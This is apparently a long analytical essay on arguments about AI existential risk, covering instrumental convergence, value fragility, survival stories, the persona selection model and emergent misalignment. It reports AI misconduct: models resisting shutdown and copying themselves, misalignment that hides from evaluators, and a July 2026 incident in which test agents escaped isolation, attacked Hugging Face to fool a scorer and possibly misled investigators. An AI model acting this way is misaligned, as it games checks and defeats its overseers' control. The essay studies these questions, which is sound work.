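Bostrom's sand-counting AI has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death, because the rest of the sand may go uncounted if someone switches it off halfway through. The same reasoning applies to any goal that extends into the future and that the agent can help achieve by continuing to run.

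The case for gathering resources is less obvious, because people often accumulate wealth for comfort or status, and an AI may care about neither. Bostrom argues that even an AI with enough computers to run on would have a use for more resources, since advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. The sand-counter could build better instruments to check its count, backup copies in case of accidents, and defences to protect them.

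More resources would also become very easy to get. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds, it would need to launch only one, and the copies could eventually colonise much of the observable universe. Even an AI that cared only about Earth would have a reason to do this, because it could use material from the rest of the universe to build defences around Earth and computers for working out how best to run the planet.

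The AI would take people into account because they might interfere with its plans and because their bodies are made of useful matter. An AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years, as long as cooperation produced the most digits. Bostrom warns that its behaviour could change at once if it expected destroying humanity to produce more. A long record of helpfulness would then show only that helping people had served the AI's goal.

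Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe how this might happen. People notice that an AI isn't doing what they intended, and they try to shut it down or change its goals. The AI resists because either would stop it from achieving its current goal. If it is far better than people at planning and persuasion, they probably can't regain control.

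An AI would have to be able to get power as well as want it. Bales and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. An AI might be far more capable than any human. Software is easy to copy, so a large number of less capable AIs might cooperate. Or people might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones.

Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion applies only to a superintelligence without serious rivals. He says an agent that can't easily get and use more resources may do better to put what it already has toward its goal. Competition with equally powerful agents also complicates the reasoning in ways he says nobody fully understands.

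### A small error in a powerful AI's values

The usual illustration of value fragility is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Wanting gold was fine, but his wish left out the other things he needed.

An AI can kill everyone if its values leave out something people need. Suppose an AI controls all the world's resources, which amount to ten units, and divides them among computers, research and food. Everyone dies without at least one unit of food. The AI values computers and research equally, with each extra unit of either worth a little less to it than the last, but it doesn't value food. It therefore puts five units into computers, five into research and none into food. Everyone starves, even though the AI shares our values on two of the three goods and has nothing against us.

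An AI that doesn't value food at all has values that are more than slightly wrong. So suppose it values food, but less than the other goods. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the units that go to computers, research and food, and let *w* be the weight the AI gives to food, where a weight of 1 would mean it values food as much as each of the others.

The outcome depends on how the AI values additional units. With constant returns, each unit of a good is worth as much to it as the last, and its total score is *a* + *b* + *wc*. With diminishing returns, each unit is worth less than the one before. We can represent this with the score √*a* + √*b* + *w*√*c*, where the first unit of computers adds 1 and the fourth adds only about 0.27. The AI then gets the highest score by giving food 10*w*²/(2 + *w*²) units.

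| Weight on food | Units of food with constant returns | Units of food with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.88 |

With constant returns, an AI that values food 90% as much as the other goods still provides none, because it can always do better by using each unit of resources for something else. With diminishing returns, people survive as long as the weight on food is above about 0.47. Whether an error is fatal therefore depends on both its size and how the AI trades one good against another.

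The example also assumes that the AI controls everything and always chooses the division with the highest score. If people kept one unit and used it to grow food, they would survive in every row of the table. They would also survive if the AI settled for a good score that left them enough food. Value fragility is therefore much more plausible for a single AI with absolute power than for one that has to share the world with others.

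Thorstad's example of a small, harmless error is an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned by a common definition, because it has an undesirable goal, but that hardly makes it dangerous. He thinks a catastrophe would require a much larger error. The AI might care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or value something else so much that this outweighed any harm to them.

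A defender of value fragility could answer that the size of an error doesn't matter much if the AI pursues the highest score without limit, as the middle column of the table suggests. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes the AI has values of that kind. The tea-loving AI would also have a reason to keep some people alive to drink the tea.

### Does power-seeking follow from arbitrary goals?

Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

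Thorstad argues that defenders of step 7 must show that many AIs would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. It isn't enough to show that power would help an AI with almost any goal, or even that most AIs would seek some power. For example, most people want to be paid, but very few would want to rule the world even if they could.

These examples show a real gap in the argument. However, the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank are human ones, and an AI with alien motives may lack them. Thorstad thinks language models give some reason for optimism. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong,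 but it is much weaker evidence of what a powerful AI would do.

Gallow examines instrumental convergence mathematically, using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. He gives each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. He assumes that these numbers are independent of one another, that they all have the same expected value, and that each is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount.

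Suppose Sia must choose between continuing to calculate pi and pausing to use humanity's atoms for something else. For any set of desires that favours using the atoms, there is an equally likely opposite set that favours continuing with pi, so the odds are even. With more than two options the odds may vary, but if each option leads to different outcomes, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given option out of three, and at least a 12.5% chance out of four.

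Gallow finds that random desires would bias Sia towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later.

To illustrate the bias towards having more choices, suppose that shutting down leads to only one possible outcome, but if Sia stays on, she can choose any of nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 90% chance of wanting to stay on. This looks like Bostrom's argument for self-preservation.

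But Gallow warns that having more choices isn't the same as surviving or gaining power, though they sometimes go together. The biases can also conflict. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her running may leave more to chance than shutting her down would. When a reader proposed a particular decision in an online discussion, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

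Gallow's even odds count against the claim he is criticising, that catastrophe is the default outcome. But as Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Bales and colleagues also point out that Gallow's negative results assume an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. The goals of real AIs will depend on how people make them. Gallow replied to this sort of objection in the same online discussion, saying that he was trying to be charitable to the thesis of instrumental convergence and asking critics which distribution they would use instead. His reply is fair when the argument for catastrophe starts from total ignorance of an AI's goals, but it doesn't help us predict what AIs trained by present methods will do.

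### When power is attractive

Tarsney also assumes that we know nothing about the AI's final goals, but he is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it lets the agent do everything the other would, and more. If the extra abilities would help with any goal at all, the agent is practically certain to choose that option.

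Survival usually fits this description, at least roughly. An agent that stays switched on can do nothing, with much the same result as being switched off, or it can do something else. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, so we may be unable to say which option gives more power. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two machines. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

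An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will choose the machine that can rule out an outcome, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas the machine that raises an outcome's probability would satisfy it with a probability of only 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes will choose the machine that raises probabilities, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Neither machine gives more power in a sense that would let us predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

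Tarsney proves that this problem is general. No ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with random goals are more likely to choose. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that we need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal before we can say that power promotes most goals, and that existing accounts may not support any dangerous kind of convergence.

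The prediction that an AI will seek power is more reliable when the AI has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any agent that maximises its expected score would want this, unless the attempt would lower its score too much or it already expected to do very well without it. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. But in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do.

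An AI can also gain power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping anyone suggested. Each can get any pizza by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Defenders of step 7 must therefore assume that people and the AI will want incompatible things. This is plausible if the AI wants unlimited resources, but it doesn't follow from the AI wanting some power.

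### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean killing everyone, drastically reducing the population for thousands of years, or leaving people unable to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't include cases where AI governs the world but otherwise leaves people free.

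If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. They describe four ways this could happen and think each faces serious difficulties.

| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been rapid, and AIs may speed it up by improving AI |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the dangerous research | Companies and countries are in a race, and the ban would have to last |
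| Alignment | Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Their goals may conflict with ours, and they may compete with us for resources |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Safeguards would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years, which is long enough for a small annual risk to become a large one. If oversight had only a 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

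Asking for a survival story makes people who dismiss the risk explain what they expect to happen instead. But a survival story can face serious difficulties and still be likely to come true, so the difficulties alone don't show that the risk is high.

The alignment story bears most directly on unknown aims. Cappelen and colleagues point out that we could survive a morally imperfect AI as long as it didn't aim to destroy humanity, either as an end or as a means to something else. It might be interested only in obscure mathematics, or it might leave to explore space. They doubt that such indifference would protect us for long, because companies would respond by building AIs that stayed on Earth and did useful work.

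Their case for expecting conflict also doesn't depend on alien minds. They think we know a lot about the goals AIs will have, because each company wants to build AI workers that promote its own success. Since companies already compete, these AIs would help some people at the expense of others. This would be a familiar kind of danger, and it could arise even if step 6 were false.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour their own people and often come into conflict with others, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. We would need to know how the conflict would lead to destruction, for example through nuclear weapons held by people willing to use them.

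Svarc makes the same complaint about power-seeking. A father needs some power to look after his children, but this doesn't mean he always has reason to get more. Besides the goal that power would serve, an AI might have many others, such as avoiding violence or deferring to people. Svarc argues that to predict destruction, we would have to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI could best achieve everything it wants by pursuing power, even if that meant destroying humanity.

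Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but reply that states differ from AI. States often keep the peace because each fears the damage the other could do. This deterrence works only if the two sides are roughly comparable in power, and people might be unable to deter a superintelligence. They add that nation-states may well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too, over thousands of years.

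Fear of retaliation is one reason strong countries leave weak ones alone, but many of their citizens would also be horrified by a massacre, even if it put them at no risk. An AI with unknown aims might have no such objection, so we can't infer from the behavior of states whether it would show restraint.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that how people treat AI may affect the danger. If people constantly destroy and replace AIs, take what they produce and frustrate their goals, an AI that wants to survive has more reason to fight. The chance of catastrophe by this path depends on how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it badly, and how likely disaster is if both happen. Someone who doubts that random goals lead to power-seeking could still think that these conditions would lead to it.

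Cappelen and colleagues also accept a fifth survival story, from Dung, in which there are many superintelligent AIs and the well-intentioned ones restrain the others. In a simple model, each AI has probability *p* of being aligned with human interests. If there is only one, humanity survives with probability *p*. If there are many, about a fraction *p* of them are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about the same fraction of the world's resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of those resources to an even chance of getting everything or going extinct, so the world with many AIs looks safer.

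The model is less encouraging if the AIs fight, because a few hostile AIs might destroy humanity before the others could stop them, and AIs designed to be safe might be weaker than their rivals. The model also assumes that the AIs' aims vary independently. If one training method gave them all the same flaw, having many of them would offer much less protection.

### Short-term, modest and task-bound aims

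The case for step 7 is much weaker if the AI's aims are limited. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires a goal that extends into the future, so an AI that cares only about the next minute has little reason to build defences or send out spacecraft. It could still do harm in that minute, but it would have no reason to plan a takeover that takes years.

An aim confined to a task can make power-seeking counterproductive. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or reusing that person's atoms would only delay the delivery. This conclusion depends largely on the goal's emphasis on speed. An AI that instead wanted to make delivery as certain as possible, however long it took, might have reason to guard the shop.

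An aim isn't safe just because it calls for a modest quantity. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could use more resources to test them again and again. As long as testing has no downside and nothing else would serve its goal better, it has a reason to continue forever.

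This would change if the AI were even slightly averse to running tests. Suppose it begins with a one-in-a-million chance of having made a mistake, and each test makes that chance ten times smaller. Suppose also that it minds running a test as much as a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake. It will run three tests and stop, because a fourth would reduce the chance of a mistake by only 0.9 in a billion. An AI that gave even slight weight to the resources it used would therefore have a reason to stop long before it threatened anyone.

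So what an AI would do depends heavily on details of its aims that step 6 leaves unknown. Someone who doesn't know those details has to give some probability to harmless aims, such as short-term or modest ones, as well as to dangerous ones. How much probability again depends partly on training. Companies want AI workers that can pursue a goal over months without supervision, which gives them a reason to train away the short-term aims that would make power-seeking pointless.

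## How alien current AI systems appear to be

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so today's language models are the only general-purpose minds made by present training methods that anyone can study. The more their behavior differs from what we would expect of a person, the easier step 4 is to defend.

### What would count as evidence

Carlsmith judges how alien an AI system is by its overall behaviour, and gives most weight to its behaviour out of distribution, in situations unlike those in its training. A system can match people on its training examples for many reasons. On his view, being humanlike more or less consists in still doing roughly what a person would do when the situation is new.

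He thinks language models have done fairly well on this test. Developers got them to behave decently with quite basic methods, and this carries over, though not perfectly, to requests unlike those in training. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the new situations that matter are ones like a real chance to seize power, and that good behaviour on unusual requests may be poor evidence of how an AI would act in them.

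Carlsmith also thinks that people who learn from the bad cases should learn from the good ones. Many took the bizarre conversations of Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in 2023, as a sign that AI is hard to align. If they were right, the shortage of similar episodes is a sign that it is easier than they feared. Suppose, for illustration, that a widely used model has a 50% chance of such an episode if models are alien underneath and a 10% chance if they aren't. One episode multiplies the odds that models are alien by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each model without an episode multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. After one model with an episode and three without, the odds are 5 × (5/9)³, or about 0.86, times their starting value. The real probabilities are unknown, and the absence of an episode is weaker evidence if a model's makers have trained it heavily not to embarrass them.

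### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), makes the most developed case that current AI systems are psychologically similar to humans. It starts from pretraining, in which a model has to keep track of what each character believes and wants in order to continue a story. In one example, a model that had only been pretrained continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. The model made David want the same job and write her a lukewarm reference. Training text also includes speeches, memoirs and quarrels on web forums, so the model learns to play a huge number of characters.

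On their account, later training picks one character out of this cast, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. People who use Claude or ChatGPT are mainly talking to the Assistant. We can ask separately whether the Assistant is alien and whether the network that plays it is. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to Hamlet, even if attributing them to the network is a mistake.

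Some of the evidence that current AI systems are not so alien is humanlike behaviour that developers had no reason to train for. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. These are all faults one would expect in a system that learned to talk by imitating people.

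In the oddest example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in human writing about AI catastrophe. The model probably took the idea from that writing, though a reader who didn't know how the researchers got the answer might mistake it for evidence of the alien mind Bostrom describes.

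Other evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. Researchers can identify patterns in it, called features, that correspond to concepts such as secrecy or sarcasm. Some of these features are active when a model processes text about people who show the trait, and activating them artificially makes the Assistant show it too. Most features seem to keep their meaning through later training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the fully trained model. Another study found a direction in the network's activity, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in models that have only been pretrained. Pushing a model the other way can make it stop identifying itself as an AI, and emotional conversations can shift it somewhat the same way.

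Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is. Features kept from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than features the network developed later, in which case researchers would mostly find the humanlike ones. Models also represent nonhuman characters. For example, features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model talks to a user.

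Under this theory, we can also guess how rewarding an answer will change a model by asking what sort of character would give that answer. Researchers found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states. Nobody would have chosen this result, but people can understand it, because a person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

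### How bad code spread

The same logic might explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The first and best-known case is the experiment by Betley and colleagues that produced self-declared Nazis. They trained models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after this training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's English summary, the effect also appeared in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and how it spreads from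 one task to another remains unclear.

Training on insecure code isn't enough to cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues didn't see it when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Marks and colleagues similarly report that models don't turn bad if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. They compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while one praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

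*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect without code, using wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance.

| Training material | Broad misbehaviour afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, unrequested and unexplained | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code presented as educational | No |
| Insecure code that the user asked for | No |
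| Wrong answers in eight other fields | Yes, and more than with insecure code |

Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. One guess is that the two kinds of answer suggest different sorts of character. Someone who gives absurd medical advice may be joking, while someone who gives plausible but harmful advice is more likely to mean harm. The researchers also found a feature that strongly controls the misbehaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

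All this suggests that the bad models are bad in a human way. However, a psychologically alien mind is one that people predict badly, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this result. Explaining a result after the fact is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting it. Marks and colleagues do mention a result closer to a prediction. If models learn how to behave from characters in their training text, then training on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs should improve them. Researchers who added such descriptions to the pretraining text got better-behaved assistants, while descriptions of malign AIs had the opposite effect.

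*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* also found that a model can learn to misbehave in the narrow task alone, but that general misbehaviour is a measurably more stable and efficient solution. Training therefore seems to produce a bad character more easily than a good character who gives bad advice. This is evidence against the view that training only teaches a model a collection of unrelated tricks, but it also shows a difference from people. A programmer whose employer makes him write careless code for a month doesn't usually come to favour enslaving humanity. A lifetime of other influences holds his character in place, so 6,000 examples wouldn't change it that much.

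*Conditional misalignment* (2026) is the follow-up most favourable to the alien reading. It found that common remedies can hide the problem without removing it. The researchers took versions of GPT-4o that had been trained partly on insecure code and gave them everyday remarks and questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Misaligned answers became more common when the prompt also contained something related to coding. A template for a web application had one of the largest effects, and a note about a Python programmer had a more moderate one.

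People also behave differently in different settings, as when someone is ruthless at work and gentle at home. But we know roughly which changes of setting matter to people, and a few lines of web template wouldn't change a person's goals. The cue makes sense only to someone who knows what the training data looked like. An evaluator relying on human intuition would be unlikely to try it, and could approve a model that was still dangerous.

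### Mistakes no person would make

Language models have their own equivalents of the altered pictures that fool image classifiers. Some that could handle advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". Others give bizarre answers to well-known riddles when someone changes a detail. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and corrected itself. Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can search for strings of jumbled words and punctuation that make it comply with harmful requests.

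Marks and colleagues think these cases are compatible with a humanlike Assistant. They compare them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not have known the right figure, but either way the writer is still trying to portray a person. The character would have stopped being a character only if the number were there for some other reason, such as to send readers a coded message. In their view, a model that miscounts the Rs is like a writer who doesn't know the boiling point, while the jumbled strings are more like getting the writer drunk.

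This may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour supports it and inhuman behaviour counts as a poor performance of a humanlike character. The only evidence against the theory would be an AI competently pursuing something that no character in its training text would pursue.

The explanation also has limited use for prediction. If the Assistant means well but the network sometimes portrays it wrongly, someone who knows the Assistant's character perfectly will still mispredict some of its behaviour, in ways that experience with people doesn't prepare them for. But errors of this kind are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A takeover would require an AI to pursue an aim steadily over a long time, and a system that contradicts itself about 3 + 5 isn't showing a steady aim. The mistakes are therefore fairly good evidence that models think differently from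 us, but much weaker evidence that they want strange things.

The same caution applies to strange prose. Carlsmith got a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind from reasoning that models wrote in a 2025 scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. He considers it an open question how to interpret such material. In more recent reasoning that also reads oddly, an OpenAI agent deciding whether to give up its own chance of success wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." People write notes to themselves this way, and the meaning is clear. Odd language makes a model harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that the model has an odd goal.

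### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In November 2025 Carlsmith observed that no AI had yet gone rogue in a worrying way in pursuit of an especially strange goal. Models had deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown, but mostly to be helpful or harmless, to complete a task, or while playing some recognisable character. In some cases they may have come to value power or survival for its own sake, as people sometimes do. He added that this could change fast.

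An incident in July 2026 was a harder test of this observation. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to obtain a hidden string of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

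Their findings on motive are almost mundane. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of roughly 30–40% of its targets. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting the flaw, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the strings.

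Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label their apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts in private data | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
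| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the scorer seemed to be the main reason, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these labels, and the investigators had little time to check them. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so the figures mostly describe that one model rather than hundreds of independent minds.

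If the labels are roughly right, Carlsmith's observation holds for this attack. A student who breaks into a professor's office to see the marking scheme does something wrong, but nobody would call the student's mind alien. The agents' excuses were familiar too. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it".

Some of what the agents did is harder to fit to a human pattern. A student wants good marks because they lead to a degree or a job, or because failing is humiliating. The agents had nothing to look forward to after the test, since each stopped running once it submitted its answer. They weren't trying to please OpenAI either, at least in any ordinary sense, because they knew they were cheating. An agent that wanted to be useful could have reported that its task was impossible. Carlsmith mentions that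 a model's motives could go wrong if it ends up focused on some strange version of reward. Passing a test is easy to understand as an instrumental goal, but wanting to pass for its own sake is rather alien, and would be a mild example of what Carlsmith describes.

A wish to pass doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, in order to get information for the others. Several of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own attempts, so they may have believed they had little to lose. Even so, at least two of them were reluctant to throw away their remaining budget at first, though they then agreed. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour. The investigation didn't cover how it arose in training.

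The agents' scruples were also peculiar. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data. Another vetoed the idea on the grounds that writing to a real person from a compromised account would be manipulative, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email also found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. People can be just as inconsistent, and a burglar may firmly object to lying. But few people would have guessed in advance where this agent would draw the line, and we would need to make that kind of prediction about a more powerful one.

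The incident also makes a reassurance that Salib and Goldstein gave in May 2025 look dated. They said that language models didn't appear to be maximisers of any kind, and that it was hard to imagine GPT-5 obsessively recounting its paperclips while it consumed the world. In July, some of the agents spent days trying increasingly extreme ways to get a passing mark, including attacking a company unconnected to the test. Their goal was ordinary, but their behaviour was closer to the old picture of a maximiser than people would have expected from the chatbots of 2025.

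### A humanlike mind or a learned performance

None of this settles what produces the humanlike behaviour. A popular image among AI researchers shows a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiling mask. On this view, the network has aims of its own, plays the Assistant because doing so serves them, and might one day stop. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the network is like an operating system, running the Assistant as a simulation and having no aims of its own. They are unsure which view is closer to the truth.

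One experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the operating system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says a coin toss will decide which task the model must do. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve an easy problem about dice, which it tends to like. If it landed tails, the model would help poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued the user's words with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test with different tasks. After pretraining alone, the same network typically gave the two results about equal probability.

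A neutral simulator should have no preference about how someone else's coin lands, but the network did. It might have acquired preferences of its own, it might have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits might have spread into everything it writes. Whatever the explanation, it preferred dice to mass poisoning, so anything behind the Assistant character seems here to share the character's preferences. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, revealing no hidden agenda.

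They also describe how a system could deceive people without a monster or a dishonest character. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know who won, but the user still gets a false impression. Someone who examined Alice and Bob separately would find both honest. The switching between them would be the strange part, and it has no good parallel in a human mind.

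Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, raises a problem for the view that the Assistant is "mere roleplay". Roleplay normally requires a player. If there is an agent behind the Assistant, we need to know what it wants, and the Assistant's good manners are poor evidence of that. If there isn't, the word "mere" is misleading, because the system contains nothing else for the performance to conceal. Shevlin prefers to treat models as minimal cognitive agents, which have beliefs and desires in a limited, graded sense.

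He also gives a reason to discount our impressions. Companies have deliberately made chatbots talk and behave more like humans, which encourages people to see minds in them. In one survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short introduction to the theory, agrees that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational, but says that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default and that Anthropic wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't humanlike.

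Both claims can be true, since design can exaggerate something that pretraining already supplies. Gemini's panic and o3's imaginary laptop are better evidence of what pretraining supplies than a chatbot's friendliness is, because friendliness helps sell the product, while no company wanted the panic or the laptop.

Even if AI systems resemble humans without being designed to, the resemblance might be superficial. In online debates, sceptics have imagined extraterrestrial children who grow up in an orphanage on Earth with nothing but television, video games and the internet. The children would learn to talk as we do, but might still want things that no human wants. Opponents reply that a network trained on human writing is more like a copy of human thought than an alien that has studied it.

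The comparison with alien children overlooks that an alien child would arrive with drives that evolution on another planet had given it, while an untrained network produces noise and has no drives for human text to cover up. If a language model ends up with inhuman motives, they probably come from what happens after pretraining, such as the reward-based training that worries Salib and Goldstein. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, and Marks and colleagues accept that any aims such programs have do not come from human characters.

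So far, developers have mostly used rewards to adjust models that could already draw on many human characters. Marks and colleagues think networks tend to reuse what they have, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same bones. Although developers greatly expanded this kind of training in 2025, Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory predicted behaviour less well that year. They expect larger amounts of it to leave more room for motives that don't belong to any character. The theory might fail first for AIs that learn to do things no one in human literature has done, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

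## Whether a safe AI must be humanlike

If reward-based training does produce motives unlike those of any human character, developers could try to make AI minds more humanlike, or they could try to make alien minds safe. Which approach would help more depends on how much of the danger comes from the minds being alien.

### Copying the human brain

In a 2015 Cambridge lecture, *Minds Like Ours*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, suggested building humanlike minds. He accepted that an AI engineered from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict, and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design. But engineers could try to make an AI humanlike instead, most obviously by basing it on the structure of the human brain. If people can predict only minds like their own, they could predict such an AI.

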